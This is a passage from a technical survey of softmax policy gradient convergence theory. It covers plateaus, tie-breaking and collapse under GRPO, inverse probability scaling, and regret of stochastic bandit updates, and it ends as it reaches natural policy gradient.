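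At the bottom of the chain, the right action yields a reward of almost 1 and the wrong one almost −1. The best policy always continues, and it has a value of at least two thirds from every state. But continuing is worthwhile only if the policy also acts well further down. Under a uniform policy, the two outcomes at the bottom cancel out, so continuing is worth less than stopping. Policy gradient responds correctly to these values by making continuing less likely.

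The bottom of the chain consists of many copies of the same two states. Each copy gets only a small share of the visits, so learning the right action there takes a number of steps proportional to |S|/η. Until then, the policy can't improve at the states above, and its probability of continuing from each of them shrinks.

Suppose that the state two places down needs T steps to learn. Li and colleagues divide what happens in the current state into stages, and their analysis gives the following picture if we leave out the factors that involve η and γ:

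1. During the T steps, continuing is the worst of the three actions. Its logit falls to about −½ log T.
2. Once the state two places down has learned, the gamble sometimes leads to a better outcome than before, which makes it slightly better than stopping. Probability moves from stopping to gambling, until the logit of stopping has also fallen to about −½ log T.
3. Policy gradient leaves the sum of the logits unchanged, so the logit of gambling is now about log T. The probability of continuing is therefore about exp(−½ log T − log T), or T^(−3/2).
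4. Continuing has now become the best action, but it starts from this tiny probability. As in a bandit, the recovery time is inversely proportional to it, which gives about T^(3/2) steps.

Each move of two places up the chain thus raises the waiting time to the power 1.5. A waiting time of 1,000 becomes about 32,000, then 5.6 million, then 13 billion. The number of such moves is proportional to the horizon, so the exponent on |S| grows exponentially with the horizon.

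The result is consistent with the 1/t theorem, which also applies to this process. The theorem allows for the enormous waiting time because its bound depends on the constant c, the optimal action's lowest probability during training, which becomes extremely small in the upper states. Li and colleagues also rule out a poor starting policy and rarely chosen starting states as explanations, since neither is present.

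The theorem is much less informative about ordinary problems. It covers discount factors above 0.96 and requires |S| to be at least a constant times (1 − γ)⁻⁶. The paper doesn't state the constant, but the inequalities in the proof imply more than 10⁴⁰ states. A sharper proof might need far fewer. The construction shows that no polynomial bound in the number of states and the horizon can hold for every Markov decision process.

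The order of training matters greatly. *Beyond Stationarity* (2023) studies problems with a fixed number of decisions and trains the policy for one decision at a time, starting with the last. While one decision is being trained, the policy for all later decisions stays fixed, so the values of the current decision's actions don't change. As a result, with a uniform start and a small enough step size, the best action's probability in each state never falls below one over the number of actions. In the chain, all states train at once, and the probability of continuing falls in the upper states before training in the lower states has made continuing worthwhile.

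### Removing the terms that close the trap

Mei and Osband change the update but keep the softmax. Exact policy gradient is a sum with one term for each action. The term for an action with a negative advantage lowers that action's logit and raises the others in proportion to their probabilities. When the policy puts nearly all its probability on a wrong action, nearly all of that increase goes to the wrong action, which keeps the policy near it.

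Their method, Delightful Policy Gradient, multiplies the term for each action a by a weight between 0 and 1,

w(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U(a) · ℓ(a) / T)),

where U(a) is the advantage, ℓ(a) = −log π(a) is the surprisal (large for rare actions), and T is a temperature that sets how sharply the weight switches. The product U(a) · ℓ(a) is the "delight". For a rare action the weight is well above one half if the action is good and close to 0 if it is bad. In the limit of zero temperature, only terms with a positive advantage remain.

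At the policy (0.01, 0.95, 0.04), the zero-temperature update raises the best action's logit at a rate of 0.0010 and action two's logit at 0.0002, compared with 0.0013 and 0.029 under plain policy gradient. The best action's rate changes little, but action two's rate falls sharply because it no longer includes the contribution from action three.

Mei and Osband prove an escape bound for the zero-temperature update. Let j be the wrong action, ε₀ = 1 − π₀(j) the probability that the starting policy π₀ gives to all other actions, and Δ the difference in reward between the best action and j. If the start is close enough to the corner of j and the best action has at least a fraction 1/K of ε₀, then within a time of

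(4K / (Δ · ε₀)) · log(π₀(j) / π₀(best))

the best action becomes at least as probable as j, or the policy leaves the region near the corner where the analysis applies.

Only the second factor is logarithmic, although the paper describes the whole escape time that way. The first factor contains 1/ε₀, and ε₀ is tiny near a corner. Under the theorem's condition, ε₀ is at most K times the best action's probability, so the bound is never smaller than 4/(Δπ₀(best)) times the logarithm. That is no better than the escape time of plain policy gradient when no worse actions are present. With two actions, the zero-temperature update is slightly slower than the plain one. Its benefit is that the best action's probability starts rising immediately instead of first falling by a further large factor. Once the policy is out of the corner, it again converges to the optimum at a rate of 1/t.

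The experiments fit this reading. Mei and Osband use rewards of 1, 1 − Δ and 0, and start with about 98% of the probability on action two (the paper gives 94%, which doesn't match its stated logits). As Δ shrinks from 0.5 to 0.01, plain policy gradient's escape time grows faster than 1/Δ, while the new method's grows almost in proportion to 1/Δ. They call the plain method's growth consistent with the exponential bound of Li and colleagues. But solving the near-corner equations above for small Δ gives growth proportional to 1/Δ², which is also faster than 1/Δ but isn't exponential.

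A second experiment used a neural network that classified images of handwritten digits and received a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Mei and Osband first trained it to give the same wrong digit for every image, for between 1 and 10,000 steps, and then trained it for 10,000 steps on the reward. The final error of plain policy gradient rose with the length of the wrong pretraining, while the new method's error stayed flat, on average over 100 runs per setting.

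The proofs assume that each state has its own logits, and the paper includes a counterexample for shared parameters. Two states occur equally often, and a single parameter sets the probability p of taking a risky action in both. The risky action gives a reward of 10 in one state and −100 in the other, and the safe action always gives 0. The expected reward is −45p, so the best choice is p = 0, and plain policy gradient moves steadily towards it. The zero-temperature update avoids collapse here only because it discards the large negative term from the second state. It settles at p = 1/11, where the expected reward is about −4.1. At a temperature of 1, the method has a similar resting point near p = 0.116.

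## What happens when several actions are equally good?

The examples so far have had a single best action. When several actions tie for best, the optimal policies form a face of the simplex, and the linearity of J doesn't determine where on that face the policy ends up. The 1/t theorem doesn't determine this either, because for bandits with ties, the proof by Mei and colleagues tracks only the total probability of the best actions.

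The policy's position on the face doesn't affect the training reward, but it can matter later. Lochab, Li and Zhang (*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, 2026) consider a change after training that disables some of the correct answers. Suppose there are ten correct answers and any two are disabled. A policy that splits its probability evenly among the ten still answers correctly 80% of the time, while one that always gives the same answer fails every time if that answer is disabled. They prove that the even split has the highest worst-case success rate.

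### The action that starts ahead

Exact policy gradient does pick a winner. (The following derivation is original here.) Let actions one and two share the highest reward r. With very small steps, the logit of each rises at the rate π(a)(r − J), so the more probable action gains faster. Now π(a) is exp θ(a)/Z, where Z is the sum of all the exponentials. Multiplying the rate by exp(−θ(a)) therefore gives (r − J)/Z, which is the same for both actions. It follows that

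exp(−θ(1)) − exp(−θ(2))

stays constant throughout training.

Suppose that actions 1 and 2 are equally good, a third action is inferior, and action 1 starts with a larger logit than action 2. Then exp(−θ(2)) always exceeds exp(−θ(1)) by the same positive amount, so θ(2) is bounded above. As the inferior action's probability tends to 0, its logit falls without limit. The three logits have a constant sum, so θ(1) must rise without limit, and π(1) tends to 1. The two good actions share the probability in the limit only if their logits start equal.

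The table shows this path for three actions with rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and initial probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The shares come from the conserved quantity, and the times (step size multiplied by the number of steps) come from an approximate numerical solution.

| π(3) | Action one's share of the tied pair | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.72 | 67 |
| 0.001 | 0.85 | 600 |
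| 0.0001 | 0.94 | 5,500 |

The suboptimality here equals π(3), so the policy earns 99% of the possible reward while action two still has a probability of 0.28. Late in training, θ(2) is nearly constant. Since the sum of the parameters is also constant, exp θ(1) grows like 1/√π(3). π(3) falls like 1/(2t), so the ratio π(1)/π(2) grows only like √t. Action one doesn't reach 99% probability until about t = 235,000, which is more than three thousand times as long as action three takes to drop below 1%.

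Finite steps change the conserved quantity slightly, but the more probable of two optimal actions still becomes more probable relative to the other. Each step changes log(π(1)/π(2)) by η(π(1) − π(2))(r − J), which is positive as long as action 1 is more probable and the policy isn't yet optimal. If two tied actions have a reward below the average, J, the sign is reversed, so their probabilities become more equal.

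Lochab and colleagues come closest to this result in print. They study Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models. GRPO samples a group of G responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, they find that the log ratio of two correct answers changes on average by

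η · A · G · (π(1) − π(2))

per update, where A is the advantage that all correct answers share. This has the same form as the exact update, and it likewise favours the leader. The formula treats A as given, though, and A shrinks as accuracy rises.

Dividing by the standard deviation slows that shrinkage. In the idealised case of very large groups, it multiplies every logit's update by the same factor, so the policy follows the same path at a different speed. The shares in the table still hold, but the ratio grows in proportion to t instead of √t.

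### Updates that keep the ratio fixed

Natural policy gradient, which measures step size by the change in the policy, changes each logit in a bandit by η(r(a) − J), without the factor π(a) in the standard policy gradient update. The logits of tied actions therefore change by the same amount, and the ratio of their probabilities stays constant. If the first two of three actions are tied for best, a policy that starts at (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) approaches (0.571, 0.429, 0).

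*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves a general version for several states. In continuous time, natural policy gradient converges to the optimal policy with the smallest KL divergence from the initial policy, averaged over the states that the optimal policy visits. If the initial policy is uniform, this favours optimal policies with high entropy. *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (2021) argues that unregularised methods that learn value estimates alongside a softmax policy have a similar bias.

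The difference between the two kinds of gradient also explains a disagreement about GRPO. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, model training as a natural-gradient flow and find that GRPO preserves the proportions among correct answers on average. Lochab and colleagues apply the ordinary gradient to the logits and find that the most probable correct answer gains on the others. GRPO as normally implemented has no natural-gradient correction, so the second model fits it better when each answer has its own logit. With a neural network, whose weights affect many answers at once, neither model is exact.

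Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar predict a much faster collapse for STaR, a method that repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers. In their model, the log ratio of two correct answers grows at the rate (p(a) − p(b))/ρ, where ρ is the total probability of correct answers. This rate tends to 1 as answer a takes up nearly all of that probability, so the ratio grows exponentially. The prediction depends on how they model the fine-tuning step. A model fitted fully to a large sample of its own correct answers would reproduce their proportions and leave the ratio unchanged.

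### How sampling noise moves the ratio

Even an update that preserves the ratio on average will change it at random when it uses a finite sample. For example, when GRPO uses groups of eight, again at (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), about 28% of updates have a group that contains a wrong response and more copies of action two than of action one, so action two gains on action one. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares this to genetic drift, the random change in the frequency of gene variants in a finite population. The fluctuation's typical size is proportional to the learning rate and to 1/√G, where G is the group size, so making groups four times as large halves it.

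If the ratio doesn't change on average, nothing pulls it back after a random move. If this pure drift continues long enough, one tied action takes nearly all the pair's probability. Each action's average share stays constant, so its chance of being the one that takes over equals its starting share, here 57% for action one and 43% for action two. The ordinary gradient adds a pull towards the leading action to this noise, so whichever action gets ahead early by chance tends to stay ahead.

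Lochab and colleagues ran a small simulation of a softmax policy over a list of outputs, three of them correct. Even when all the outputs started with equal probability, GRPO collapsed the policy onto a random one of the three correct outputs. The exact gradient would have kept those three equally probable forever.

The noise fades as training succeeds, because a group that contains only correct responses gives each of them an advantage of zero and changes nothing. Drift among the correct answers therefore depends on the model still making mistakes. Lochab and colleagues also describe the loss of an answer as irreversible once its probability is far below 1/G, because training then hardly ever samples it. With G = 8 and a probability of 0.001, the answer appears in about 0.8% of groups, so recovery is slow and unlikely, but it always remains possible under a softmax policy.

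### Does expected reward itself cause the collapse?

Sinha and colleagues argue that the policy inevitably collapses even when the rewards are equal, whatever the exploration strategy, entropy bonus or optimisation algorithm.

For exact policy gradient, the conserved quantity supports the paper's claim about the direction in which the ratio changes. But the ratio again grows more slowly than the paper claims, like √t rather than exponentially. The effect also depends on the algorithm, since natural policy gradient maximises the same expected reward but keeps the ratio fixed. The paper's abstract describes the log ratio as evolving linearly in the difference between the two rewards, which is the law for natural policy gradient, where equal rewards produce no drift.

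Their most direct experiment has two outcomes of equal reward on a grid, with 35 paths to outcome A and 7 to outcome B. GRPO found both early in training but ended up choosing A almost 100% of the time, despite an entropy bonus. A policy that treated all 42 paths alike would choose A 83% of the time, so the unequal number of paths explains the direction of the collapse but not its full extent.

### Inverse probability scaling

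Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, and treating that probability as a constant when computing the gradient. The logits then change at the rate

r(a) − π(a) · R,

where R is the sum of the rewards of all outcomes. At (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) with rewards of 1, 1 and 0, plain policy gradient raises the two tied logits at rates of 0.12 and 0.09. The scaled update raises them at 0.2 and 0.4, so the action that is behind catches up. The rates are zero when π(a) = r(a)/R, and Sinha and colleagues prove that the policy converges to this point. Here it is (0.5, 0.5, 0).

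A language model has too many possible outcomes to track the probability of each, so the IPS-GRPO algorithm uses each outcome's frequency within the group instead. Suppose a group of eight contains answer A five times, answer B twice and one wrong answer. The scaled rewards are 1.6 for each A and 4 for each B, so the rewards for each answer total 8. However, a correct answer that is missing from the group gets no credit, so the method can't directly restore an answer that the policy no longer samples.

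Sinha and colleagues ran their main language-model test on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems that each have a known, finite set of valid answers. Depending on the task, the model must produce causal graphs that fit the results of interventions, block structures that match a view from above, or Boolean expressions that fit observations. They trained Gemma-3 4B, a small open model, with a reward of 1 for any valid answer and 0 otherwise. They then measured the share of valid answers that repeated sampling recovered, averaged over five runs, and compared their method with GRPO and with FlowRL, which is also designed to match probabilities to rewards.

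| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| Block structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

These are large differences on problems with exact ties, the case the method is designed for. The comparison doesn't include the model before training, so it can't show how much of the gap is diversity that GRPO removed.

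The causal-graph result is also the best of 15 combinations of group size and lower limit on the estimated frequency. The others ranged from 17.6% to 42.2%, with no steady trend as either setting changed. With groups of four, the method recovered 17.6%, barely more than GRPO. The limit made no difference at that size because any answer that appears has an estimated frequency of at least 0.25, and the highest limit was 0.2.

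The advantage was less consistent on a grid task with several equally good regions, where Sinha and colleagues measured the distance from probabilities proportional to reward. Scaling reduced this distance from 0.028 to 0.003 in two dimensions, but only from 0.00052 to 0.00037 in four. The measure also favours IPS-GRPO, because GRPO doesn't aim for proportional probabilities.

When rewards are unequal, making probabilities proportional to rewards lowers the expected reward. With rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, the scaled method settles at (0.5, 0.45, 0.05), which gives an expected reward of 0.91, compared with 1.0 for always taking the best action. If one outcome is worth 1 and a thousand others are worth 0.01 each, the best outcome gets only 9% of the probability. Adding a constant to every reward also changes the target probabilities, although it has no effect on exact policy gradient. For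 example, adding 1 to each of the three rewards above moves the target to (0.4, 0.38, 0.22).

### Do rewards really tie?

Right-or-wrong scoring produces exact ties whenever a question has more than one acceptable response, such as two derivations of the same answer. A learned reward model gives each response a real number, and two different responses will rarely get exactly the same one. A single response is then usually optimal, and the argument that the policy converges to putting all its probability on one response applies again.

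But a near-tie can behave like a tie for a long time. Let the rewards be 1, 0.999 and 0, and start from (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), so that the slightly worse action two is ahead. The logarithm of π(2)/π(1) then changes at approximately

(π(2) − π(1)) · π(3) − 0.002 · π(1) · π(2).

The first term pushes the policy towards the leading action, and it dominates while action three still has some probability. In an approximate numerical solution, action two's share of the pair's combined probability rises to about 83% at around t = 1,600. The reward difference of 0.001 only then begins to reverse the trend, and action one needs several thousand more units of time to draw level. A run that stops before action one catches up favours the worse action because that action started ahead.

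The molecule-design experiments by Sinha and colleagues use graded rewards, which combine predicted binding strength, drug-likeness and other criteria. Inverse probability scaling raised the number of distinct molecules scoring above 0.80 from 5,695 to 7,371, and the number above 0.85 from 418 to 1,580. Under a stricter rule on how a chemist could make the molecule, the standard method produced one molecule above 0.80 and the scaled version produced 1,478. So the scaling can help even without exact ties, at least when the aim is to find many good candidates rather than only the best one.

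With several states, two actions can be equally good under the optimal policy but have different values during training. Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2021), in *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde*, describe how training may come to favor one of them because the policy still acts badly in the states that the other leads to. Once the policy improves in those states, the other action may temporarily have the higher value, but its probability is so small that the update is extremely slow. Their own 1/t theorem therefore assumes a unique optimal policy. They also doubt that the proof by Mei and colleagues covers ties with several states, because one of its steps sums over the actions that look best under the current policy instead of the optimal ones. They accept the proof for bandits, and don't claim that the 1/t rate fails.

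## What changes when the gradient is estimated from samples?

The updates so far have used the true gradient, except in the discussion of drift between tied actions. Computing the true gradient requires knowing the average reward of every action, and an algorithm with that information could pick the best one directly. In practice, the algorithm samples an action, receives one reward and updates the policy from that. The noise in these updates can push the policy towards a wrong action that exact policy gradient would have avoided.

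### One draw at a time

At each step, the stochastic gradient bandit algorithm draws an action a from the current policy and observes a reward R. It then changes the logits by

- η · (1 − π(a)) · R for the action a,
- −η · π(b) · R for every other action b.

If the reward is positive, an action's logit therefore rises when the algorithm draws that action and falls when it draws another. Weighting each case by its probability gives an average change of η · π(a) · (r(a) − J), which is the exact policy gradient update, so the estimate is unbiased.

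Individual steps can still be very different from the average. The table shows the possible changes at the policy (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and η = 0.4.

| Draw | Probability | Change in θ(1) | Change in θ(2) | Change in θ(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action one | 0.665 | +0.134 | −0.098 | −0.036 |
| Action two | 0.245 | −0.239 | +0.272 | −0.032 |
| Action three | 0.090 | −0.027 | −0.010 | +0.036 |
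| Average | | +0.028 | +0.001 | −0.029 |

One draw in three lowers the best action's logit. Even the worst action gains when the algorithm draws it, because its reward is positive.

### Noise that fades at the corners

Near a corner, almost every sampled action is the dominant one, and the factor 1 − π(a) makes its update tiny. Sampling any other action still causes a large change, but this rarely happens. In the three-action example, the average squared length of the sampled gradient is 0.40 at the uniform policy and 0.017 at (0.98, 0.01, 0.01).

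Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, turn this into a bound. For rewards between −1 and 1, the average squared length is at most 4(1 − π(k)), where k is the most probable action. The quantity 1 − π(k) is in turn at most 2K^(3/2)/Δ² times the length of the true gradient. (In this paper, Δ is the smallest difference between any two actions' average rewards.)

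The step size η can stay constant even with sampled gradients, because the noise shrinks along with the gradient. In most stochastic optimisation problems the noise stays the same size, so the step size has to shrink, which slows convergence. For softmax policy gradient, the expected gain from a step is about η‖∇J‖², and the expected loss from noise is proportional to η² times the curvature of J times the average squared length of the sampled gradient. The curvature and the average squared length are each at most a constant times ‖∇J‖, so the loss is at most a constant times η²‖∇J‖², which is always smaller than the gain if η is small enough.

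For η = Δ²/(40K^(3/2)), Mei and colleagues conclude that the expected suboptimality after t steps is at most C/t, with

C = 80 · K^(3/2) / (Δ² · E[c²]).

As before, c is the lowest probability the best action has at any point in the run, but it is now random, and E[c²] is the average of its square over runs. With exact gradients and a uniform start, c can't be below 1/K, but sampling noise can push it lower. For the three-action example, η is about 0.00005. Even if the best action never dropped below its initial probability of one third, C would be about 374,000, and the bound would guarantee a suboptimality below 0.1 only after 3.7 million steps.

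The method does better in simulation than the theorem guarantees. With ten actions, a uniform start and η = 0.01, far above what the theorem allows, the error averaged over ten runs fell roughly like 1/t for two million steps. Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, report a potential problem with the theorem's proof and repair it for the case of two actions. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, calls the problem small but expects the corrected result to have extra logarithmic factors.

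### Convergence at any constant step size

*Small steps no more* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2024) proves that the sampled update converges to the best action with probability 1 for any constant step size, if no two actions have the same average reward.

The central step is to show that the algorithm can't end up drawing a single action forever. Suppose that from some point on it draws only action i. By an extension of the Borel–Cantelli lemma, an action is drawn only finitely often exactly when its probabilities, added up over all steps, have a finite sum. The other actions' probabilities therefore have finite sums. Each later update to any logit is at most a constant times one of these probabilities or their total, so the total movement of every logit is finite. But then every action's probability stays above some positive number, so its sum over all steps is infinite, which contradicts the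 assumption.

At least two actions are therefore sampled infinitely often. If there are only two actions, the best one must be sampled infinitely often. Its logit rises on average at every step, and the proof shows that these average increases eventually add up to more than the accumulated noise. A longer argument covers three or more actions.

### Why the limit says little about a finite run

The theorem gives no bound on how long convergence takes. An action whose probability has become low is seldom sampled, so its logit is seldom corrected, and a training run can end before the correction happens.

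Baudry and colleagues analyse a two-action problem that isolates this effect. Action one gives a random reward of +1 or −1, with mean Δ > 0, and action two always gives 0. Each update is proportional to the reward, so the policy changes only when action one is drawn. With Δ = 0.1 and η = 0.4, ten rewards of −1 in a row reduce the probability of action one from 0.5 to 0.0012, and the next draw of it takes about 830 steps on average. Such a streak has a probability of about 0.03%. With η = 0.04, the same streak would reduce the probability of action one only to 0.39.

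A short calculation (original here) shows why the average run can do badly although almost every run recovers. When the best action's probability p is small, the expected wait until its next draw is 1/p. A payment of −1 multiplies this wait by about exp(2η), and a payment of +1 multiplies it by about exp(−2η). For η = 0.4 these factors are 2.23 and 0.45. Good payments are more common, at 55%, so in the long run the wait shrinks and the policy recovers. But the average factor per draw is

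0.55 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 2.23 ≈ 1.25,

so the average wait grows by a quarter with each draw. A few very unlucky runs, with enormous waits, dominate this average. At η = 0.05 the average factor is 0.995, and the average wait shrinks too. The two regimes meet at η = ½ log((1 + Δ)/(1 − Δ)), which is close to Δ when Δ is small.

This is also the threshold in the theorem by Baudry and colleagues. They measure regret, the total reward lost over T steps compared with always taking the best action. Regret grows like log T when the policy converges at a 1/t rate, and in proportion to T when a run stays on a wrong action. Above the threshold, the expected regret on this problem grows at least roughly as fast as T^(1 − Δ/η), which is T^0.75 in the example with η = 0.4. For step sizes slightly below Δ, they prove a logarithmic upper bound on regret for every two-action problem with rewards between −1 and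 1. With Δ = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the bound is about 120 over a million steps, whereas always choosing the worse action would give a regret of 100,000.

The simulations show the same split. Most runs either converged at a rate of 1/t or still had too few draws of the best action when they ended. At any constant step size, the regret that accrues after a run has found the best action grows logarithmically, so only the failed runs can make total regret grow faster.

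Choosing η below the threshold requires knowing the gap, which a learner usually doesn't know. Baudry and colleagues show that with two actions, η = √(log T / T), which doesn't depend on the gap, keeps the regret at order √(T log T) or less.

### How noise opens the trap

With three or more actions, a smaller disturbance can be enough. The difference between the best action's logit and that of an inferior action a changes on average by

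η · [π(a) · Δ(a) + (π(best) − π(a)) · L]

per step, where Δ(a) is the reward lost by choosing a and L is the current suboptimality. If the best action is at least as probable as a, both terms are positive or zero. If it has fallen behind, the second term is negative, and it can outweigh the first when L is large compared with Δ(a). This is the self-trapping described earlier. Exact gradients avoid it from a uniform start, but sampling noise can push the best action behind and set it off.

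Lattimore's upper bound uses a step size small enough to make this unlikely. Let n be the number of steps, k the number of actions, and Δ_min and Δ_max the smallest and largest gaps. If

η ≤ Δ_min² / (120 · Δ_max · log(nk)),

then with high probability the best action's logit never falls more than 1 below any other, and the expected regret is of order k · log k · log n / η. The theorem also covers several tied best actions. For the three-action example and a million steps, the permitted step size is about 0.000006. If the constant that the bound leaves unspecified were 1, the regret bound would be about 7 million, while the worst possible regret is 900,000. The bound would say something useful only beyond about 11 million steps.

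A lower bound suggests that the square of the gap is necessary, although it looks pessimistic next to the two-action threshold. In *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), Lattimore studies a continuous-time version of the algorithm on a problem with one action worth 1, one worth 1 − Δ, and many worth 0. The many bad actions quickly lose their probability to the top two. Because the top two differ so little in reward, noise largely determines how they share that probability, and one comes to dominate before the difference has had much effect. If the number of actions is at least a constant times log(n/Δ), and η lies between a constant times Δ² and a constant divided by k, the expected regret is proportional to nΔ. A substantial share of runs must then spend most of their steps on the second-best action. Lattimore believes, but does not prove, that the result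 would not hold with only three actions.

Jia and Ouyang (2026), in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove logarithmic regret for constant step sizes up to about Δ_min/k, which is much larger than Δ² when the gap is small. This seems to conflict with the result above, but their bound contains a constant that grows exponentially with the number of actions. With ten actions, gaps from 0.1 to 0.9 and η = 0.01, the constant exceeds 10¹⁴. In Lattimore's problem the number of actions grows with log n, so the constant is larger than n and the bound allows linear regret. Jia and Ouyang also prove almost sure convergence at any constant step size in continuous time, but note that this doesn't imply low expected regret, because rare paths can dominate the average.

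A step size that grows during training might partly avoid this problem. Lattimore points out that much larger steps are safe once the best action has a clear lead. But the best action is unknown during training, so the algorithm can't measure that lead directly.

### Committing to an action forever

The sampled version of natural policy gradient is more dangerous. After drawing action a and observing R, it adds η · R/π(a) to the logit of a and leaves the others unchanged. Dividing by π(a) compensates for how rarely the algorithm draws a, so the average change is η · r(a), the same as in the exact update. But the sampled update has no factor 1 − π(a) to shrink it near a corner.

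Suppose that two actions always pay 1 and 0.9, the policy starts uniform, and η = 0.4. If the algorithm keeps drawing the worse action, its probability goes from 0.5 to 0.67, 0.78, 0.85 and so on. The probability that this continues forever is the infinite product

0.5 × 0.67 × 0.78 × 0.85 × …

Each factor equals 1 − ε, where ε is the best action's probability at that step. The infinite product is positive exactly when the sum of the ε values is finite. Each draw raises the logit by at least 0.36, so ε eventually shrinks by about 30% per draw and the sum is finite. The product is about 0.16, so in roughly one run in six the algorithm never tries the best action.

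Under the ordinary sampled gradient, the same streak also increases the worse action's probability, but ε falls only like 1/(0.72t). The sum of 1/t over all steps is infinite, so the probability that the streak never ends is zero. The probability that it lasts 1,000 steps is about 0.00005.

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) generalize this comparison in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* using the committal rate. The committal rate of an action a is the largest power α for which 1 − π(a) shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α when the algorithm draws a at every step. It is 1 for the ordinary softmax gradient and infinite for the natural gradient. They prove that almost sure convergence to the best action requires a rate of at most 1 for every inferior action. Sampled natural gradient violates this condition and has a positive probability of settling on any of the actions.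 Chung and colleagues (2020) had already shown this for two actions.

A committal rate of 1 also caps the speed of convergence. If an algorithm commits equally fast to the best action and to some inferior one, and drawing the best action never sets the algorithm back, it can't both converge to the best action almost surely and do so faster than 1/t. Natural policy gradient converges exponentially fast with exact gradients, but with samples the same aggressive steps can commit it permanently to an inferior action. These theorems assume that rewards are positive and that each action always pays the same amount, so the failures come entirely from which actions happen to be drawn. The theorems still hold if each update averages over a fixed number of draws.

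Mei and colleagues propose a way around the trade-off: run the sampled natural gradient several times independently and keep the best run, since each has some chance of converging quickly to the best action. If each run failed with probability 0.2, five runs would all fail about 0.03% of the time. Mei and colleagues also use the theory to explain why practical methods derived from the natural gradient give such different results with different random seeds, though they leave open how the safeguards in those methods change the analysis.

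### What a baseline changes

A baseline is a number b that the algorithm subtracts from each reward before the update. If b doesn't depend on the sampled action, subtracting it doesn't change the average update, because the policy's probabilities always sum to one. But it changes the individual updates, which can determine whether a run gets trapped.

For sampled natural gradient, subtracting b changes the drawn action's logit by η(R − b)/π(a) relative to the others. In the two-action example with rewards of 1 and 0.9, the value of b has the following effects:

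- Below 0.9, each draw of either action raises its own probability, and the algorithm can still commit to the worse one.
- Between 0.9 and 1, a draw of the best action raises its probability and a draw of the worse action lowers its own. The policy converges to the best action almost surely, and exponentially fast.
- Above 1, every draw makes the drawn action less likely, so the policy wanders forever without settling.

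When b is in the middle range, the algorithm converges quickly and with certainty, but choosing such a b requires knowing the best action's reward and the gap. The variance of the natural gradient estimate is unbounded near a corner in this range too, yet the algorithm converges, so large variance doesn't cause the failures.

The ordinary gradient converges without a baseline. A good baseline improves only the constants in the convergence rate, by reducing the range of the rewards, and a poor one can slow learning. In the ten-action simulations by Mei, Zhong and colleagues, runs that started with a probability of only 0.02 or 0.03 on the best action did worse when the baseline was the average past reward. Most early draws picked an inferior action, so the baseline was close to that action's reward, and each draw of the best action raised its logit by less than it would have without a baseline.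 The average update is the same with or without the baseline, so the difference must come from the size of individual steps.

### Telling noise from the objective

In a bandit with one best action, exact policy gradient started from the uniform policy never collapses onto a wrong action, so practical collapse onto one from that start requires sampling noise. This applies to the unlucky streaks that Baudry and colleagues describe and to Lattimore's accidental winners, although for the accidental winners the exact part of the update helps widen the lead that noise creates. The lock-in of natural gradient also comes from noise, since its exact version converges to the best action from any starting policy.

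Plateaus after a bad start and practical collapse onto the best action don't require sampling noise, because both occur with exact gradients. Mei, Zhong and colleagues prove that the lower bound on the time to escape a plateau also holds for the sampled update.

With the ordinary gradient, changing the step size can indicate whether sampling noise caused a collapse. Using a tenth of the step size for ten times as many steps leaves the exact path almost unchanged but divides the variance of the accumulated noise by about ten. Averaging each update over ten draws, with the same step size and number of steps, has a similar effect. If a run still collapses onto the same wrong action, the cause is probably the starting policy or the structure of the problem. If collapse becomes rarer, or falls on different actions with different random seeds, noise is the more likely cause.

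## How fast is the natural gradient, and what policy is left if it is stopped early?

In a bandit, exact natural policy gradient approaches the best action exponentially fast from any starting policy. Its policy after any number of steps has an exact formula, which shows what kind of policy remains if training stops early.

### An update without the factor π(a)

Plain policy gradient measures step length in logits, which is a poor guide to how much the policy changes. With two actions, raising one action's logit by 1 moves its probability from 0.5 to 0.73, but only from 0.99 to 0.996. Natural policy gradient corrects for this with the Fisher information matrix F, which approximates the KL divergence that a small change in the logits causes. For a softmax bandit, F has π(a)(1 − π(a)) on the diagonal and −π(a)π(b) elsewhere.

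Multiplying F by the vector of rewards gives π(a)(r(a) − J) for each action a, which is exactly the policy gradient. Applying the inverse of F to the gradient therefore gives the rewards back. (F has no ordinary inverse, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the policy. The pseudoinverse returns the rewards minus a constant, which has no effect.) The update is

θ(a) ← θ(a) + η · r(a).

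After t steps each logit has grown by ηt · r(a), so

π_t(a) = π₀(a) · exp(ηt · r(a)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The odds of the best action against one that is worse by Δ are the initial odds multiplied by exp(ηtΔ).

Agarwal and colleagues point out that this is the classical multiplicative weights algorithm. Liu and colleagues describe each step as choosing the next policy to be the p that maximises η · J(p) − KL(p‖π_t). Methods of this form, which trade a gain in the objective against distance from the current point, are called mirror descent.

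Each step multiplies the best action's probability by exp(η · r(best)) and divides it by the policy's average of exp(η · r), which is at most exp(η · r(best)). The best action's probability therefore never falls, and the self-trapping that delays plain policy gradient doesn't occur.

### From 1% to 99.9%

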